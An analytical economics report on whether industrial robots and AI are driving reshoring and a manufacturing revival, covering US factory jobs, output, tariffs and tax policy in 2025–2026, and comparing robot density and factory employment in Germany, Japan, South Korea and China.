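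However, a company that buys robots may grow by taking customers from competitors that don't. If its imports rise by $1 million while a shrinking competitor's fall by $1 million, the country's total imports don't change. Industry data include both companies, which is one reason to look at Dijkstra and Wacker's own results. They compared 15 manufacturing industries in 35 countries, using averages for 2004–2008 and 2014–2018.

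Industries with the largest increases in robot use raised their output by about 18 percent more over the decade than those with the smallest. Their foreign inputs grew by about 16 percent more and their domestic inputs by about 13 percent more, though both estimates are imprecise. Their own value added grew slightly faster than output. As a result, the domestic share of production inputs barely changed. Dijkstra and Wacker conclude that robots "reinforce existing global production structures".

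Dijkstra and Wacker go further and call robot-driven reshoring a myth for whole economies, which is more than their measure can show. If a company brings home the assembly of a finished product, its industry's output rises, and the industry's use of foreign inputs may rise in proportion. The domestic share then stays the same, so their method would count the returning factory as ordinary growth. Growing industries may also buy more robots, and Dijkstra and Wacker acknowledge that their results are correlations.

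Nguyen's own study, which covers 60 countries from 2008 to 2019, finds that automation reduces reshoring. The study is weak evidence about factory robots because it counts computers and communications equipment as automation, and service industries account for most of the result.

### Robots and uncertainty

Robots may matter most when something else gives companies a reason to leave low-wage countries, as the tariff did in the example. Faber, Kilic and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Global Value Chains in a World of Uncertainty and Automation*, with political and economic uncertainty as the reason to leave. Their data covered 19 industries in 18 rich countries, and their suppliers in 17 developing countries, from 2000 to 2014.

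They measured each industry's exposure from where it bought its inputs in 2000. An industry's exposure rose if it had bought heavily from a country that later became unstable. They then compared industries where robots could do much of the work with industries where they couldn't, judging this from the kinds of jobs each industry had in the United States in 1980.

Greater uncertainty led to reshoring only in industries suited to robots. In those industries, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to uncertainty reduced inputs from developing countries by about 10 percent. The effect was larger after the 2008 financial crisis, when companies may have become more cautious and borrowing was cheap. In other industries, companies instead bought more from other rich countries.

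However, the ratio of domestic to foreign inputs increased only because foreign inputs fell, and purchases from domestic suppliers did not rise. Faber and colleagues suggest that companies did the work in their own plants, which is plausible, but input data can't confirm it. Dijkstra and Wacker argue that companies may buy robots because they can no longer rely on foreign suppliers, in which case the loss of a supplier causes both the robots and the reshoring.

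Companies that leave a distant supplier may switch to a nearby one instead of producing at home. Faber and colleagues found no clear evidence of such shifts between developing countries. But *Exposure to Digital Automation and Jobs in Global Value Chains* (2026) reports that European industries' purchases from within Europe have recovered since 2012, even as they sell more outside it.

### Why the results differ

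The table lists the main statistical studies that followed trade, investment or inputs over time.

| Study | Years | What it follows | Effect of more robots in rich countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faber | 1990–2015 | Mexican jobs and exports | Lower |
| *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* | 2004–2014 | Mexican exports to the United States | Slower growth |
| Bonfiglioli and colleagues | 1990–2015 | American use of foreign inputs | Less offshoring |
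| Krenz and colleagues | Up to 2014 | Ratio of domestic to foreign inputs | More reshoring |
| Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers | About two decades | Rich countries' trade with poorer ones | More imports, even more exports |
| Hallward-Driemeier and Nayyar | 2004–2015 | New plants in poorer countries | More, except where robot use is very high |
| Stapleton and Webb | 1990–2016 | Spanish companies' imports and subsidiaries | More |
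| Dijkstra and Wacker | 2004–2018 | Domestic share of inputs | No clear change |

Of the four studies that find less offshoring or more reshoring, three concern the United States, and two of those examine its trade with Mexico. Faber notes that when Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers looked only at the United States, they no longer found that robots increased imports from developing countries. Mexican factories did a lot of assembly work for American companies, some of it in industries that use many robots, such as carmaking. Bangladesh mainly exports clothes, which robots still struggle to sew, so robots are unlikely to bring that work back.

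The measures also differ. An industry can buy a smaller share of its inputs abroad while its total imports rise, as in the example of the machine maker. So some reshoring could have occurred alongside the growth in imports that Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers found, and poorer countries don't necessarily sell less when an industry buys a larger share of its inputs at home.

The effect may also depend on how many robots an industry already uses. An industry's first robots often replace expensive domestic workers and help it grow, while later ones may also replace foreign workers. Hallward-Driemeier and Nayyar's turning point is consistent with this, as is the OECD's finding that robots had only recently slowed offshoring. There is fairly good evidence that robots slow new offshoring in some industries, but much weaker evidence that they bring back production that has already left. None of these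 studies finds a large return of factory jobs.

All these data end before the first robot foundation models appeared, and most end by 2016. If learned control lets robots do the varied handling and sewing that companies often sent abroad, factories could need so little labour that wages become unimportant. Production might then return in industries where it never has.

But learned control could also remove one advantage of producing at home. Faber's argument that companies put robots in the United States depends partly on the shortage of integrators in poorer countries. If a factory in Vietnam can download a model and teach it a new job in a few days, it needs fewer local integrators, and its remaining workers still cost less than American ones.

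## What the US figures for 2025 and 2026 show about a factory revival

In October 2026, American factories produced about 2.6 percent more than in January 2025, with roughly the same number of workers. Spending on new factory buildings was about a third lower than two years earlier. Politicians and economists have variously called this period a renaissance, a recovery and a failure, partly because they start counting in different months and use different statistics.

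### The government's case

The White House Council of Economic Advisers published *The State of American Manufacturing* on 10 October 2026. According to *Key American industry seeing blue-collar jobs boom* (D'Abrosca, 2026), the council reported 72,000 new factory jobs in 2026, which it credited to reshoring and tariffs, and a 7.9 percent rise in blue-collar wages since January 2025. Stanton adds that it described a "new renaissance" in American steel production.

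The official job figures have improved since then. By November 2026, factories employed 117,000 more people than at their low point in December 2025. Anna Smith (2026) reports in *November Jobs Report* that factories added 13,000 jobs in November, while the whole economy lost 6,000.

The administration also cites a monthly survey of purchasing managers, the people who buy a factory's materials. The survey had shown growth for 11 months in a row by November, the longest run since 2022. Business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *White House Says U.S. Manufacturing Added 72,000 Jobs in 2026* (2026).

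### Counting the jobs

December 2025 is a favourable starting point for measuring job growth because factories had been losing jobs for almost three years. Employment fell from 12.90 million in January 2023 to 12.67 million in January 2025 and 12.58 million that December, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) series in *Supporting manufacturing employment* by the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank close to the unions. The 117,000 jobs gained since December 2025 make up for the losses of 2025 but only about a third of those since January 2023.

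Other counts are less encouraging.

| Count | Where it comes from | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Official payrolls | Monthly BLS survey of almost 120,000 employers in all industries | Down 93,000 during 2025, then up 117,000 by November 2026 |
| Preliminary benchmark | Unemployment insurance records, which cover nearly every employee | 67,000 fewer jobs in March 2026 than the survey found |
| ADP | Records of companies whose payrolls ADP processes | Roughly flat over the past eight months |
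| Production workers | The same BLS survey, without managers and office staff | Very little recovery |

The monthly survey can miss jobs lost at companies that close and jobs created at new ones, so the BLS corrects it once a year using the insurance records. The survey showed a loss of 68,000 factory jobs between March 2025 and March 2026, and the preliminary correction raises that to 135,000, according to *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers* (Baker, 2026). Baker writes that the final correction is usually close to the preliminary one, but Goldman Sachs expects the final correction to be smaller this time, according to Econbrowser's *So Much for the Manufacturing Employment Renaissance* (2026).

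If the correction stands, factories employed about 40,000 fewer people in November 2026 than in January 2025. The correction would weaken the claim of a recovery during 2026 less, because the BLS normally spreads a correction evenly over the 12 months before March. About 50,000 of the 67,000 would therefore fall before the December low, and the gain since then would shrink only from 117,000 to about 100,000.

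Chinn (2026) points out in *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?* that ADP's figures raise more doubt about the recovery itself. But ADP's customers are not a random sample of employers, so its series could be the one that is wrong. Insurance records for the months after March will eventually show which series is more accurate.

The figures for production workers matter most for judging the promise of factory work. They include maintenance and repair staff, so they would cover the mechanics' jobs that Howard Lutnick promised in 2025. If total manufacturing employment recovers but the number of production workers doesn't, most of the new jobs must be for engineers, managers and office staff.

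In early 2026, Econbrowser's *How's Sector Employment Doing during This Promised Manufacturing "Golden Age"* reported that production workers' total hours had risen since January 2025 while factory employment had fallen. This is one sign that demand for production workers was stronger than their headcount suggests, since companies often lengthen shifts before they hire.

### Surveys and output

The purchasing managers' survey measures how widespread growth is, not how large. For each question, the Institute for Supply Management (ISM) adds the percentage of managers who report an increase to half the percentage who report no change. A result above 50 counts as expansion. Lincicome (2026), in *American Manufacturing Is Surging*, repeats an example from the economist Dave Hebert in which one large company lays off 1,000 people and two small ones each hire five. The employment index is then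 66.7, although the three companies have 990 fewer workers.

The headline index averages five such results: new orders, production, employment, inventories and delivery times. Slower deliveries raise the index because they usually mean suppliers are busy. In 2026 they could also mean that the war with Iran had disrupted shipping. Companies also stockpiled materials because of the war, which raised orders and inventories.

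The survey was still a useful early indicator. In April the White House's *Trump Effect* (2026) announced a four-year high in factory activity. American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* objected that output and employment were falling at the end of 2025, but the survey covered the first three months of 2026. Output then rose in every month up to July. Lincicome, a trade specialist at the libertarian Cato Institute who opposes tariffs, called the renaissance "missing in action" in January but later acknowledged the improvement.

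The Federal Reserve's production index measures how much factories make. The Fed bases its monthly estimates on counts of physical products, or on hours worked in industries where such counts aren't available, and corrects them later using fuller records. In November 2026 it lowered its estimate of growth since January 2025 from 4 to 2.6 percent. That is about 1.5 percent a year, close to the 1.4 percent that Lincicome gives as the median for 2001 to 2019. Even in the uncorrected figures, output in July was about 2.5 percent below its mid-2018 level.

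A few industries account for much of the growth. According to Bureaucracy Times' *America's Manufacturing Recovery Is Uneven as Factory Construction Falls* (2026), the uncorrected figures showed output rising 2.2 percent in the year to October, or 1.2 percent without vehicles and selected high-technology products. Factories were also using 76 percent of their capacity, below the long-run average of 78.2 percent, so many could produce more without new buildings or machines.

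### Buildings and machines

Spending on factory construction fell from an annual rate of $246.5 billion in October 2024 to $202.7 billion in October 2025 and $168.6 billion in October 2026. The fall followed a boom in which investment in factory buildings, adjusted for inflation, grew by 24 percent in 2022, 52 percent in 2023 and 21 percent in 2024. Investment fell by 13 percent in 2025 but was still almost twice its 2021 level.

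The totals don't show how much of the fall comes from plants being finished and how much from companies starting fewer new ones. But a revival would last only if new projects replaced the finished ones, and so far they haven't.

The White House nevertheless claims large gains in factory construction jobs. In early November it put the gain at nearly 112,000 since Donald Trump took office, and a month later its spokesman claimed over 100,000 since the start of 2026. Lincicome calls such claims "bogus". They are hard to reconcile with the fall in spending, unless the count includes contractors who mostly work on other buildings, such as data centres.

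Equipment investment is the strongest part of the government's case. It grew at an annual rate of 20.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4.9 percent over the three months. Investment in industrial equipment grew at an annual rate of 24.7 percent. But these figures cover all businesses, including data centre owners, so buying AI servers raises equipment investment without adding anything to a factory.

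### What companies have pledged

The White House website lists major investments by the amounts that companies and foreign governments have promised to spend. Nobody audits the list against later spending, and the promises cover much more than factories. One of the largest is Apple's pledge of $600 billion over four years. The first $500 billion, announced in 2025, included data centres, offices, television productions and purchases from American suppliers.

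A pledge can also include older plans. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has promised to invest $265 billion in the United States, and Trump travelled to Arizona in December 2026 for the groundbreaking of the fifth phase of its campus there. About $65 billion of the pledge dates from before 2025, under the Biden administration, which offered the company subsidies. TSMC expected that $65 billion to create about 6,000 permanent jobs, or one for every $11 million. Much of the cost of a chip plant is machines, many of them imported.

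The best-known count of reshored jobs comes from the Reshoring Initiative, a group that encourages companies to bring production back. The group draws on company statements and news reports, and includes jobs at new plants built by foreign companies. It counted roughly 900,000 announced jobs for 2022 to 2024, but factory employment in November 2026 was only about 160,000 higher than at the end of 2021.

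That gap could exist even if companies kept their promises, because the Reshoring Initiative counts jobs that companies plan to add, while payrolls also reflect closures and layoffs elsewhere. A company that announces 500 factory jobs may take five years to fill them. But a large total of announced jobs can coincide with hardly any growth in employment. Solman (2026) found the same contrast in a March report for PBS, *Trump promised a manufacturing boom, but factory jobs continue to decline*.

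### Tariffs

Tariffs make imports more expensive, so customers should buy more from American factories. The Coalition for a Prosperous America, which campaigns for tariffs, reports that domestic producers' share of American demand rebounded in 2025 (CPA, 2026). EPI's figures give this some support, since the trade deficit in manufactured goods fell from 4.2 percent of GDP at the end of 2024 to 3.6 percent a year later.

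But the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, reports that the trade deficit in all goods reached a record in 2025 and that many importers switched to other foreign suppliers instead of American ones. Importers had also rushed to buy before the tariffs began, which raised the total for the year. The improvement in the manufactured goods deficit doesn't seem to have lasted. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Trump Administration Promised a Manufacturing Revival in 2026* (2026) reports that this deficit widened again in the first half of 2026.

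Tariffs also raise costs for American manufacturers. Suppose a company sells a washing machine for $600, makes a profit of $30 and uses $60 of steel. If tariffs raise the price of steel by 15 percent, the machine costs $9 more to make. The company loses 30 percent of its profit on each machine unless it raises its price. It can do that more easily at home, where competing imports may also face tariffs, than in export markets.

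Something similar has happened with steel. Scott Laing, the University at Buffalo economist, told Stanton that steelmakers have benefited from a 50 percent tariff, but domestic prices have risen by double digits for every company that uses steel. The Democratic staff of the Joint Economic Committee argues that small manufacturers find such costs hardest to absorb.

In a forthcoming paper that Lincicome describes, Jason Miller and colleagues used five regional surveys of manufacturers and found that the 2025 tariffs raised input costs by more than companies could raise their prices. The tariffs also reduced hiring and investment by more than they reduced orders.

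The timing doesn't suggest that tariffs helped either. The average duty on manufactured imports peaked at 12.1 percent in October 2025, when output was stagnant. After the Supreme Court struck down the broadest tariffs in February 2026, the average fell below 8 percent and output grew faster. Lincicome also calculated the duties collected on each industry's products, and found that the industries that contributed most to growth, aerospace and computers and electronics, had the least protection. Some heavily protected industries shrank.

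This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments tend to protect industries that are already in trouble. The decline of clothing factories could be a reason for the high tariffs on clothing rather than a result of them. New plants also take years to build, so tariffs from 2025 could still raise output later. For now, though, the protected industries aren't adding capacity, and with construction falling, there is little sign that they soon will.

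### Tax deductions

The 2025 tax law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment from their taxable profits in the year they buy it, instead of spreading the deduction over several years. The total deduction is the same, but an earlier tax saving is worth more.

At a tax rate of 21 percent, deducting a $1 million machine evenly over seven years saves $30,000 in tax each year. At 8 percent interest, those savings are worth about $156,000 today. Deducting the whole cost in the first year is worth about $194,000, so the change equals a discount of nearly 4 percent on the machine. The actual gain is smaller, because companies could already deduct part of the cost immediately.

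The law temporarily allows the same treatment for factory buildings, which companies normally deduct over 39 years. By the same calculation, this is a discount of about 13 percent. That makes the fall in construction more striking, although more building may follow once companies have had time to design plants and get permits.

Tax cuts are a plausible cause of the rise in equipment investment, and Lincicome considers them one of the main reasons for the recovery. Estimates of their effect on the economy vary widely. The Tax Foundation expects the permanent deductions to raise GDP by 0.7 percent in the long run, while the Council of Economic Advisers' *Economic Report of the President* (2026) puts the effect of the whole law at 4.6 to 4.9 percent within four years.

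The deductions also make after-tax profits a poor measure of a revival. EJ Antoni of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wrote that manufacturing profits were soaring. Menzie Chinn replied in Econbrowser's *EJ Antoni* (2026) that these were profits after tax. After-tax profits rise when companies can deduct equipment sooner, even if their factories are no more productive. In the second quarter of 2026, they also included refunds of the tariffs that the court had struck down. Chinn found much less change in profits before tax.

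### Subsidies from before 2025

Joe Biden's administration subsidised chip plants through the CHIPS Act and battery and clean energy plants through the Inflation Reduction Act, both passed in 2022. Laing attributes the recent fall in factory construction to the completion of these projects.

The same projects probably explain part of the growth in output. Semiconductor and related production rose 15.3 percent in the year to October 2026, before the Fed's correction. A plant that starts production in 2026 usually started construction at least two years earlier, so tariffs from 2025 can't have prompted companies to build it, although demand for AI chips now helps keep such plants busy.

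The subsidies didn't produce a lasting rise in factory employment either. Furman (2026), who was Barack Obama's chief economist, writes in *Every President Tries It. It Never Works.* that Biden boasted in early 2024 of 800,000 new factory jobs, just before a year in which 202,000 were lost. Most of the 800,000 were a recovery from the pandemic.

### AI as a customer

AI has so far affected American factories mainly by increasing demand for their products. Data centres need transformers, cables, cooling equipment and steel, so a plant that makes transformers gets more work whether or not it uses AI.

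The clearest evidence comes from *The big exceptions to the American manufacturing jobs decline*, by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a research organisation in Washington. EIG found that nearly every branch of manufacturing lost jobs between the 2023 peak and the end of 2025. Electrical equipment was an exception, with 9.1 percent more workers than in 2019. Dedicated data centres more than doubled their purchases of electrical equipment and components between 2019 and 2024, after adjusting for inflation.

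Prices suggest that factories struggled to meet demand. The six main groups of customers for these products bought 15.4 percent more by volume but spent 51.9 percent more, so prices rose by about 32 percent (1.519 ÷ 1.154), compared with general inflation of roughly 20 percent. Makers of cooling equipment and structural metals also added jobs, while most neighbouring industries shrank.

If tariffs were responsible, imports of these goods should have fallen, but EIG found no fall in imports of electrical equipment in 2025. Lincicome reports that imports of capital goods other than vehicles, which include servers, rose 39 percent in volume between the end of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, while American production of similar goods also grew. Kevin Hassett, who chairs the Council of Economic Advisers, sees the record imports as evidence that companies are equipping new factories. Some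 surely are, but factory construction is falling, so most of this equipment is more likely going to data centres.

Four Federal Reserve economists, whose paper Lincicome summarises, estimated what would have happened without the AI boom. In their model, the 2025 tariffs would have cut imports by 10 percent and GDP by 0.7 percent. GDP would have fallen by 1 percent if the same tariffs had applied to everything, including the data-centre equipment that was exempt.

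Demand from data centres has created fewer jobs than might be expected from its effect on output. Electrical equipment makers added 7,100 jobs in the year to March 2026, an increase of 1.7 percent, but they employ only about 3 percent of factory workers. Orders may also fall once companies have built the data centres they want, because they will then mainly need replacements and repairs.

Aerospace has gained more jobs than any other manufacturing industry since 2023. EIG attributes this growth to record orders from airlines and Boeing's recovery from strikes and safety scandals.

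### AI and robots as factory workers

If robots were driving the recovery, output, and perhaps employment, should have grown most in the industries that install the most robots. The table compares preliminary figures for robot installations in 2025 with what happened in each industry.

| Industry | Robots installed in 2025 | Output and jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Cars and car parts | 13,500 | Output up 9.5% in the year to October 2026; fewer jobs than in 2024 |
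| Electrical and electronics | About 3,000 | Semiconductor output up 15.3% in the same year; more jobs in electrical equipment |
| Metal and machinery | About 3,000 | Jobs in fabricated metals up 0.7% in the year to March 2026 |
| Food | About 3,000, up 30% | Lost jobs in 2025 |
| Aerospace | Not a major buyer | One of the two largest contributors to output growth; largest job gain since 2023 |

Only the car industry looks much like a revival led by robots, because it is producing more with fewer workers. But car makers bought slightly fewer robots in 2025 than in 2024. Nearly half of the year's growth in output came in October 2026, when production jumped 4.4 percent, and a jump that sudden is much more likely to reflect orders or factory schedules than automation. Lincicome adds that the industry's capacity and investment have hardly grown.

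Food plants did buy many more robots as they lost workers. Baker suggests that food manufacturers couldn't fill jobs that migrants used to do. If so, the labour shortage could have led them to buy the robots. EIG also mentions Chinese tariffs on American food, which would have reduced the need for workers without any automation.

By a rough calculation, the additional robots can explain little of any factory revival. American factories installed about 38,500 robots in 2025, roughly 4,100 more than the year before. If each robot does the work of two people, the extra 4,100 do the work of about 8,200 people, or less than 0.1 percent of the factory workforce. Even all 38,500 would add the equivalent of only about 0.6 percent of the workforce, and some of them replaced older robots. Factories installed nearly as many robots in 2024, when there was no revival.

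AI software could raise output without appearing in robot statistics. ITIF's *Comments to Office of Science and Technology Policy Regarding a Strategic Plan* (2025) cites a 2024 Auburn University survey of smaller American manufacturers in which 28 percent used AI. Factories make slightly more than in January 2025 with about the same number of people, so output per worker has risen. But longer hours and the use of idle capacity would also raise output per worker, and factories that adopted earlier kinds of AI often became less productive at first. Any contribution from AI software is probably small so far.

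There is little sign that robots have made wages unimportant when companies decide where to produce. Coates (2026), who runs the Reshoring Institute, writes in *Reshoring Gains Ground in Defense and Advanced Manufacturing* that military orders, domestic content rules and support for chipmaking are bringing in new production. Labour costs still hold back reshoring in other industries.

### Whether this is a revival

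The most persuasive case for a revival rests on output rather than tariffs or jobs. Ip (2026), in *America Is in the Middle of a Stealth Manufacturing Boom*, pointed out that output had grown by 2.3 percent since January 2025 while employment fell. Ip attributed the growth to demand, noting that imports had also grown in several of the industries where production was strong. The number of workers factories need to make each product has been falling for decades, so falling employment alone doesn't show that manufacturing is in decline. The job gains later in 2026 strengthen Ip's case, but the Fed's correction weakens it.

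The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) replied in *No, America is not in a "stealth manufacturing boom"* that tariffs were cancelling out the forces that should have helped factories. Manufacturers had record demand from data centres and a large tax cut, yet output grew at about its usual pace, which on this view is disappointing. Laing's word for the period, "recovery", fits the evidence better than "boom" or "failure".

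Others argue that governments shouldn't aim for factory jobs at all. Lincicome (2026) makes this case in *There's Nothing Special About Factory Jobs*, citing what modern factory work is like. Baker, who is on the left, agrees on one important point, that factory jobs have lost most of their pay advantage over the past four decades as unions declined. A new factory job is therefore no longer necessarily better than other jobs.

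The White House also defends its policy on security grounds. In *Strengthening America's Industrial Supply Chains* (2026), it argues that the country needs domestic sources of critical inputs and federal purchases can support new industries. By that standard, the right measure would be how much of each critical product the country can make, and a chip plant with few workers could be a success. But the administration also promised jobs, so it can't use the security argument to excuse a lack of them.

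EPI still considers factory jobs worth pursuing, because skilled workers and suppliers learn from each other when they are close together, and the country loses that knowledge when plants close. It blames the strong dollar, which makes American exports expensive and imports cheap, and argues that no recent president has seriously tried to lower it. EPI estimates very roughly that eliminating the trade deficit in manufactured goods would bring back close to 3 million jobs. Factories would then employ nearly 16 million people, about 10 million short of the administration's apparent target of 16 percent of the workforce.

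## Robots and factory employment in Germany, Japan, South Korea and China

American factories still use fewer robots per worker than several of their competitors, so American figures can't show what happens to manufacturing in a country that has automated heavily. Germany, Japan and South Korea are closer to that level of automation. China matters because its wages are much lower and it now buys more robots than the rest of the world combined.

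### Five countries compared

The robot densities below are the latest from the International Federation of Robotics, as given in Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026). The shares of GDP are World Bank estimates, and the employment and output figures come from national statistics. All figures except the densities are rounded.

| Country | Robots per 10,000 factory employees, 2025 | Manufacturing's share of GDP, 2010 and 2024 | Factory employment | Factory output, 2015 to 2025 |
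|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 | 28%, 26% | 4.6 million in 2015, 4.4 million in 2025 | Up about 20% |
| Germany | 469 | 20%, 18% | 5.3 million in 2014, 5.7 million in 2019, 5.4 million in 2025 | Down about 10% |
| Japan | 452 | 21%, 20% | 10.4 million in 2015, 10.5 million in 2024 | Down about 8% |
| United States | 323 | 12%, 10% | 12.3 million in 2015, 12.7 million in November 2026 | Little change |
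| China | 193 | 32%, 25% | 125 million in 2013, 105 million in 2023 | Up about 80% |

The German employment figures cover only companies with at least 50 employees, and the Chinese figures leave out the self-employed, so readers can compare the countries' employment trends but not their levels.

Manufacturing did not do best in the countries with the most robots per worker, which suggests that robots alone are not enough to preserve it. Among Germany, Japan, South Korea, China and the United States, output grew fastest in China, which has the fewest robots per worker, and fell in Germany and Japan, which have more than the United States. Manufacturing's share of GDP fell in all five countries.

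Five countries are far too few to isolate the effect of robots, because so much else differs between them. German factories lost their supply of cheap Russian gas in 2022. The yen lost about 30 percent of its value against the dollar between 2020 and 2024, which should have helped Japanese exporters. Japan's factories have kept their workforce roughly steady even though the country has about 7 million fewer people of working age than in 2010. In South Korea, much of the growth in output came from memory chips, which were in strong demand worldwide.

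A country's robot density depends partly on its mix of industries. Suppose car and electronics plants everywhere have 1,000 robots per 10,000 workers and all other plants have 50. A country with 40 percent of its factory workers in cars and electronics then has a density of 430, and a country with 10 percent has a density of 145, even though plants of the same type are equally automated in both. The International Federation of Robotics attributes South Korea's high density to these two industries.

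Causation can also run the other way, since a growing industry buys machines of every kind. The federation expects moving production to high-wage countries to lead companies to buy more robots.

### Germany's job losses

Germany is a good test of the claim that robots protect manufacturing in high-wage countries. It has the third-highest robot density in the world and some of the highest factory wages.

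The claim looked plausible until 2019. German factories were adding both robots and workers, and exports of cars and machinery, many of them to China, were growing strongly. Since then, the factories have kept adding robots but lost workers. IFR's *Global robotics race Korea Singapore and Germany in the lead* put Germany's robot density at 415 in 2022, so it rose by 13 percent in the three years to 2025, while output fell.

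German industrial companies employed 5.43 million people at the end of September 2025, about 120,000 fewer than a year earlier, according to the Federal Statistical Office. The car industry lost nearly 49,000 jobs, more than 6 percent of its workforce, even though it is Germany's largest user of robots and should therefore have gained the most protection from them.

Robots are unlikely to have caused most of these losses. German factories installed only 24,800 robots in 2025, according to dpa-AFX's *Autoindustrie bremst Robotik-Ausbau in Deutschland* (2026), and many of them must have replaced old ones. Output fell along with employment, which suggests weak demand and lost competitiveness. If automation were driving the job cuts, output should have held up. Chinese carmakers have taken customers from German ones, first in China and increasingly elsewhere. Robots also don't reduce the gas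 costs of energy-intensive industries such as chemicals, where output fell by more than a tenth after 2022.

Germany's experience therefore refutes the claim that a country with enough robots will keep its factories. It does not rule out the weaker claim that Germany would have lost even more without them. Manufacturing's share of the economy is still nearly twice as large in Germany as in the United States, but that was already true in 2010, so it is weak evidence of what robots have done since.

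Falling employment also makes Germany look more automated. Germany lost 2.2 percent of its factory workers in the year to September 2025. With no new robots, a loss of that size would raise robot density from 449 to 459 (449 ÷ 0.978). Density actually rose from 449 to 469 between 2024 and 2025, so job losses may account for about half of the increase.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan's factories employ about as many people as they did ten years ago but produce less, despite a weak yen and a robot density close to Germany's. This is partly because Japanese companies have built many of their newer plants abroad, near their customers. Robot installations in Japan fell sharply in 2025, and the International Federation of Robotics doesn't expect a major recovery soon.

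South Korea offers the best support for optimists about reindustrialisation. Its factories produce about a fifth more than in 2015 with slightly fewer workers, so output per worker has risen by about a quarter. Chips account for a large part of the increase in output. Chip plants need automation mainly because people carry dust and make mistakes, so they would need it even if Korean wages were low.

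Using robots also hasn't made South Korea a leader in building them. NewsTomato's *로봇 강국 '민낯'…쓰는 건 '1등', 경쟁력은 '꼴찌'* (2026) reports that South Korea came last, with 72.9 points, when a Korean government research institute scored six countries on the competitiveness of their industrial robot makers. Japan scored 95.5, Germany 88.4 and China 79.4. China had overtaken South Korea in 2023. Only about 44 percent of the core parts in Korean robots are made in South Korea. A country that automates with imported machines keeps the factories that use them, but the jobs making those machines are abroad.

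### Why China's robot density fell by 70 percent

For several years, politicians and journalists cited figures from the International Federation of Robotics as proof that Chinese factories were more automated than American ones. The federation put China's robot density at 470 in 2023, ahead of Germany and Japan. In September 2025 Müller gave a figure of 567 for 2024. In April 2026 the federation cut its 2024 figure to 166, which moved China from third place in the world to 22nd. The number of robots had not changed, and the federation cited updated labour data from China's National Bureau of Statistics.

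A density and a count of robots are enough to work out how many workers the federation assumed:

Workers = robots ÷ density × 10,000

Müller reports that 4,663,773 robots were in use worldwide at the end of 2024, of which 43.5 percent, or about 2.03 million, were in China. For that number of robots, a density of 567 per 10,000 factory workers implies that China has 35.8 million factory workers, and a density of 166 implies 122 million.

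In *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, the blogger ameliakmichael had already worked out where the lower number probably came from. China's statistical yearbook listed 35,778,000 manufacturing employees in "urban non-private units" in 2023, a category left over from the planned economy that excludes private companies and rural ones. Dividing 2.03 million robots by that employee count gives a density of 567, the figure Müller published, so the explanation is almost certainly right.

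China's 2023 economic census counted 105 million manufacturing employees and another 18 million self-employed people. The total of 123 million is close to the 122 million used to calculate the new figure, so the federation now seems to include the self-employed. That may be too broad, since a tailor working alone, for example, is unlikely to use an industrial robot. Counting only employees would make China's robot density about a sixth higher, but still far below that of the United States.

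The correction also lowered the world average, from 177 to 132. The old average implies about 264 million factory workers and the new one about 353 million, and the Chinese workers added by the correction account for nearly all of the difference.

South Korea's robot density has changed less, but just as oddly. According to the IFR, it was 1,012 in 2023, rose 21 percent to 1,220 in 2024, then fell 13 percent to 1,066 in 2025. Changes in the number of robots can't explain either movement. South Korea had about 392,000 robots in 2024 and has installed around 31,000 a year since 2019, so the total would have grown by only about 8 or 9 percent a year even if factories had retired none.

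The count of workers must therefore have changed. The 2024 density implies 3.2 million Korean factory workers. If the number of robots stayed about the same in 2025, the new density implies nearly 3.7 million, and Korean factories certainly didn't hire half a million people in a year. The federation has not explained the change, but it probably switched to a different or revised employment series. Our World in Data lists South Korea's labour ministry as an earlier source. Korea's household survey, which includes the self-employed and very small workshops, counts about 4.4 million factory workers, which would give a density of roughly 890. South Korea has the world's highest robot density whichever of these counts is used.

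Figures for growth in robot density are more reliable than figures for its level, as long as the method stays the same. On the new basis, China's density rose by 147 percent between 2020 and 2025, compared with about 35 percent in the European Union and 24 percent in North America. If density kept growing at its 2025 rate of 16 percent in China and 5 percent in the United States, China would overtake the United States around 2030.

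A national average is also a poor guide to the factories that compete with each other. German carmakers compete with large Chinese car plants, but China's national average includes millions of people in small workshops. China's car industry installed 78,900 robots in 2025 and built about 34 million vehicles, which is 2.3 new robots per thousand vehicles, compared with about 1.3 in the United States. Chinese car plants were adding capacity, so this doesn't show that they are more automated, but they are clearly not short of robots.

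### China's plans and its factory jobs

The Chinese government has promoted robots for a decade. In 2023, 17 government bodies issued a plan to double China's 2020 robot density by 2025. IFR's *Robot Density nearly Doubled globally* put the 2020 density at 246 on the old basis, so the target was about 490. China met the target on either basis, since its density more than doubled in the new figures too.

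China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 shifts the emphasis from buying robots to making them more capable. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes a turn in AI research towards physical uses, with robots as a main driver of growth. The Communist Party's proposals for the plan, published in October 2025, listed "embodied AI", meaning AI that controls a body such as a robot's, among the industries of the future. They also called for manufacturing to keep a reasonable share of the economy, which is similar to the American aim. In November 2025 the government's planning agency warned of excess in the humanoid industry, where more than 150 companies were making robots, many of which were nearly identical.

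Xinhua reports that the plan also stresses self-reliance. Chinese companies supplied 55 percent of the robots installed in the country in 2025.

Robots were probably not the main cause of the loss of some 20 million Chinese factory jobs between the censuses of 2013 and 2023. Nearly all of the fall came before the 2018 census. China's factories added only about half a million robots between 2013 and 2018, so each would have had to replace about 40 people to account for the loss. Between 2018 and 2023 they added about 1.1 million, and the number of employees barely changed. The earlier losses probably had more to do with the closure of surplus steel and coal-related plants, rising wages that sent clothing and shoe production to countries such as Vietnam, and young people's preference for service jobs. Since 2018, fast-growing output may have made up for the work that robots took over.

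### Factories with almost nobody in them

Chinese companies and state media often describe "dark factories" that run with the lights off. The best-known recent example is a plant in Beijing where the electronics company Xiaomi can make 10 million phones a year. Xiaomi says the key processes at the plant are fully automated, which does not mean that nobody works there. The plant's capacity is about 6 percent of the company's annual phone sales.

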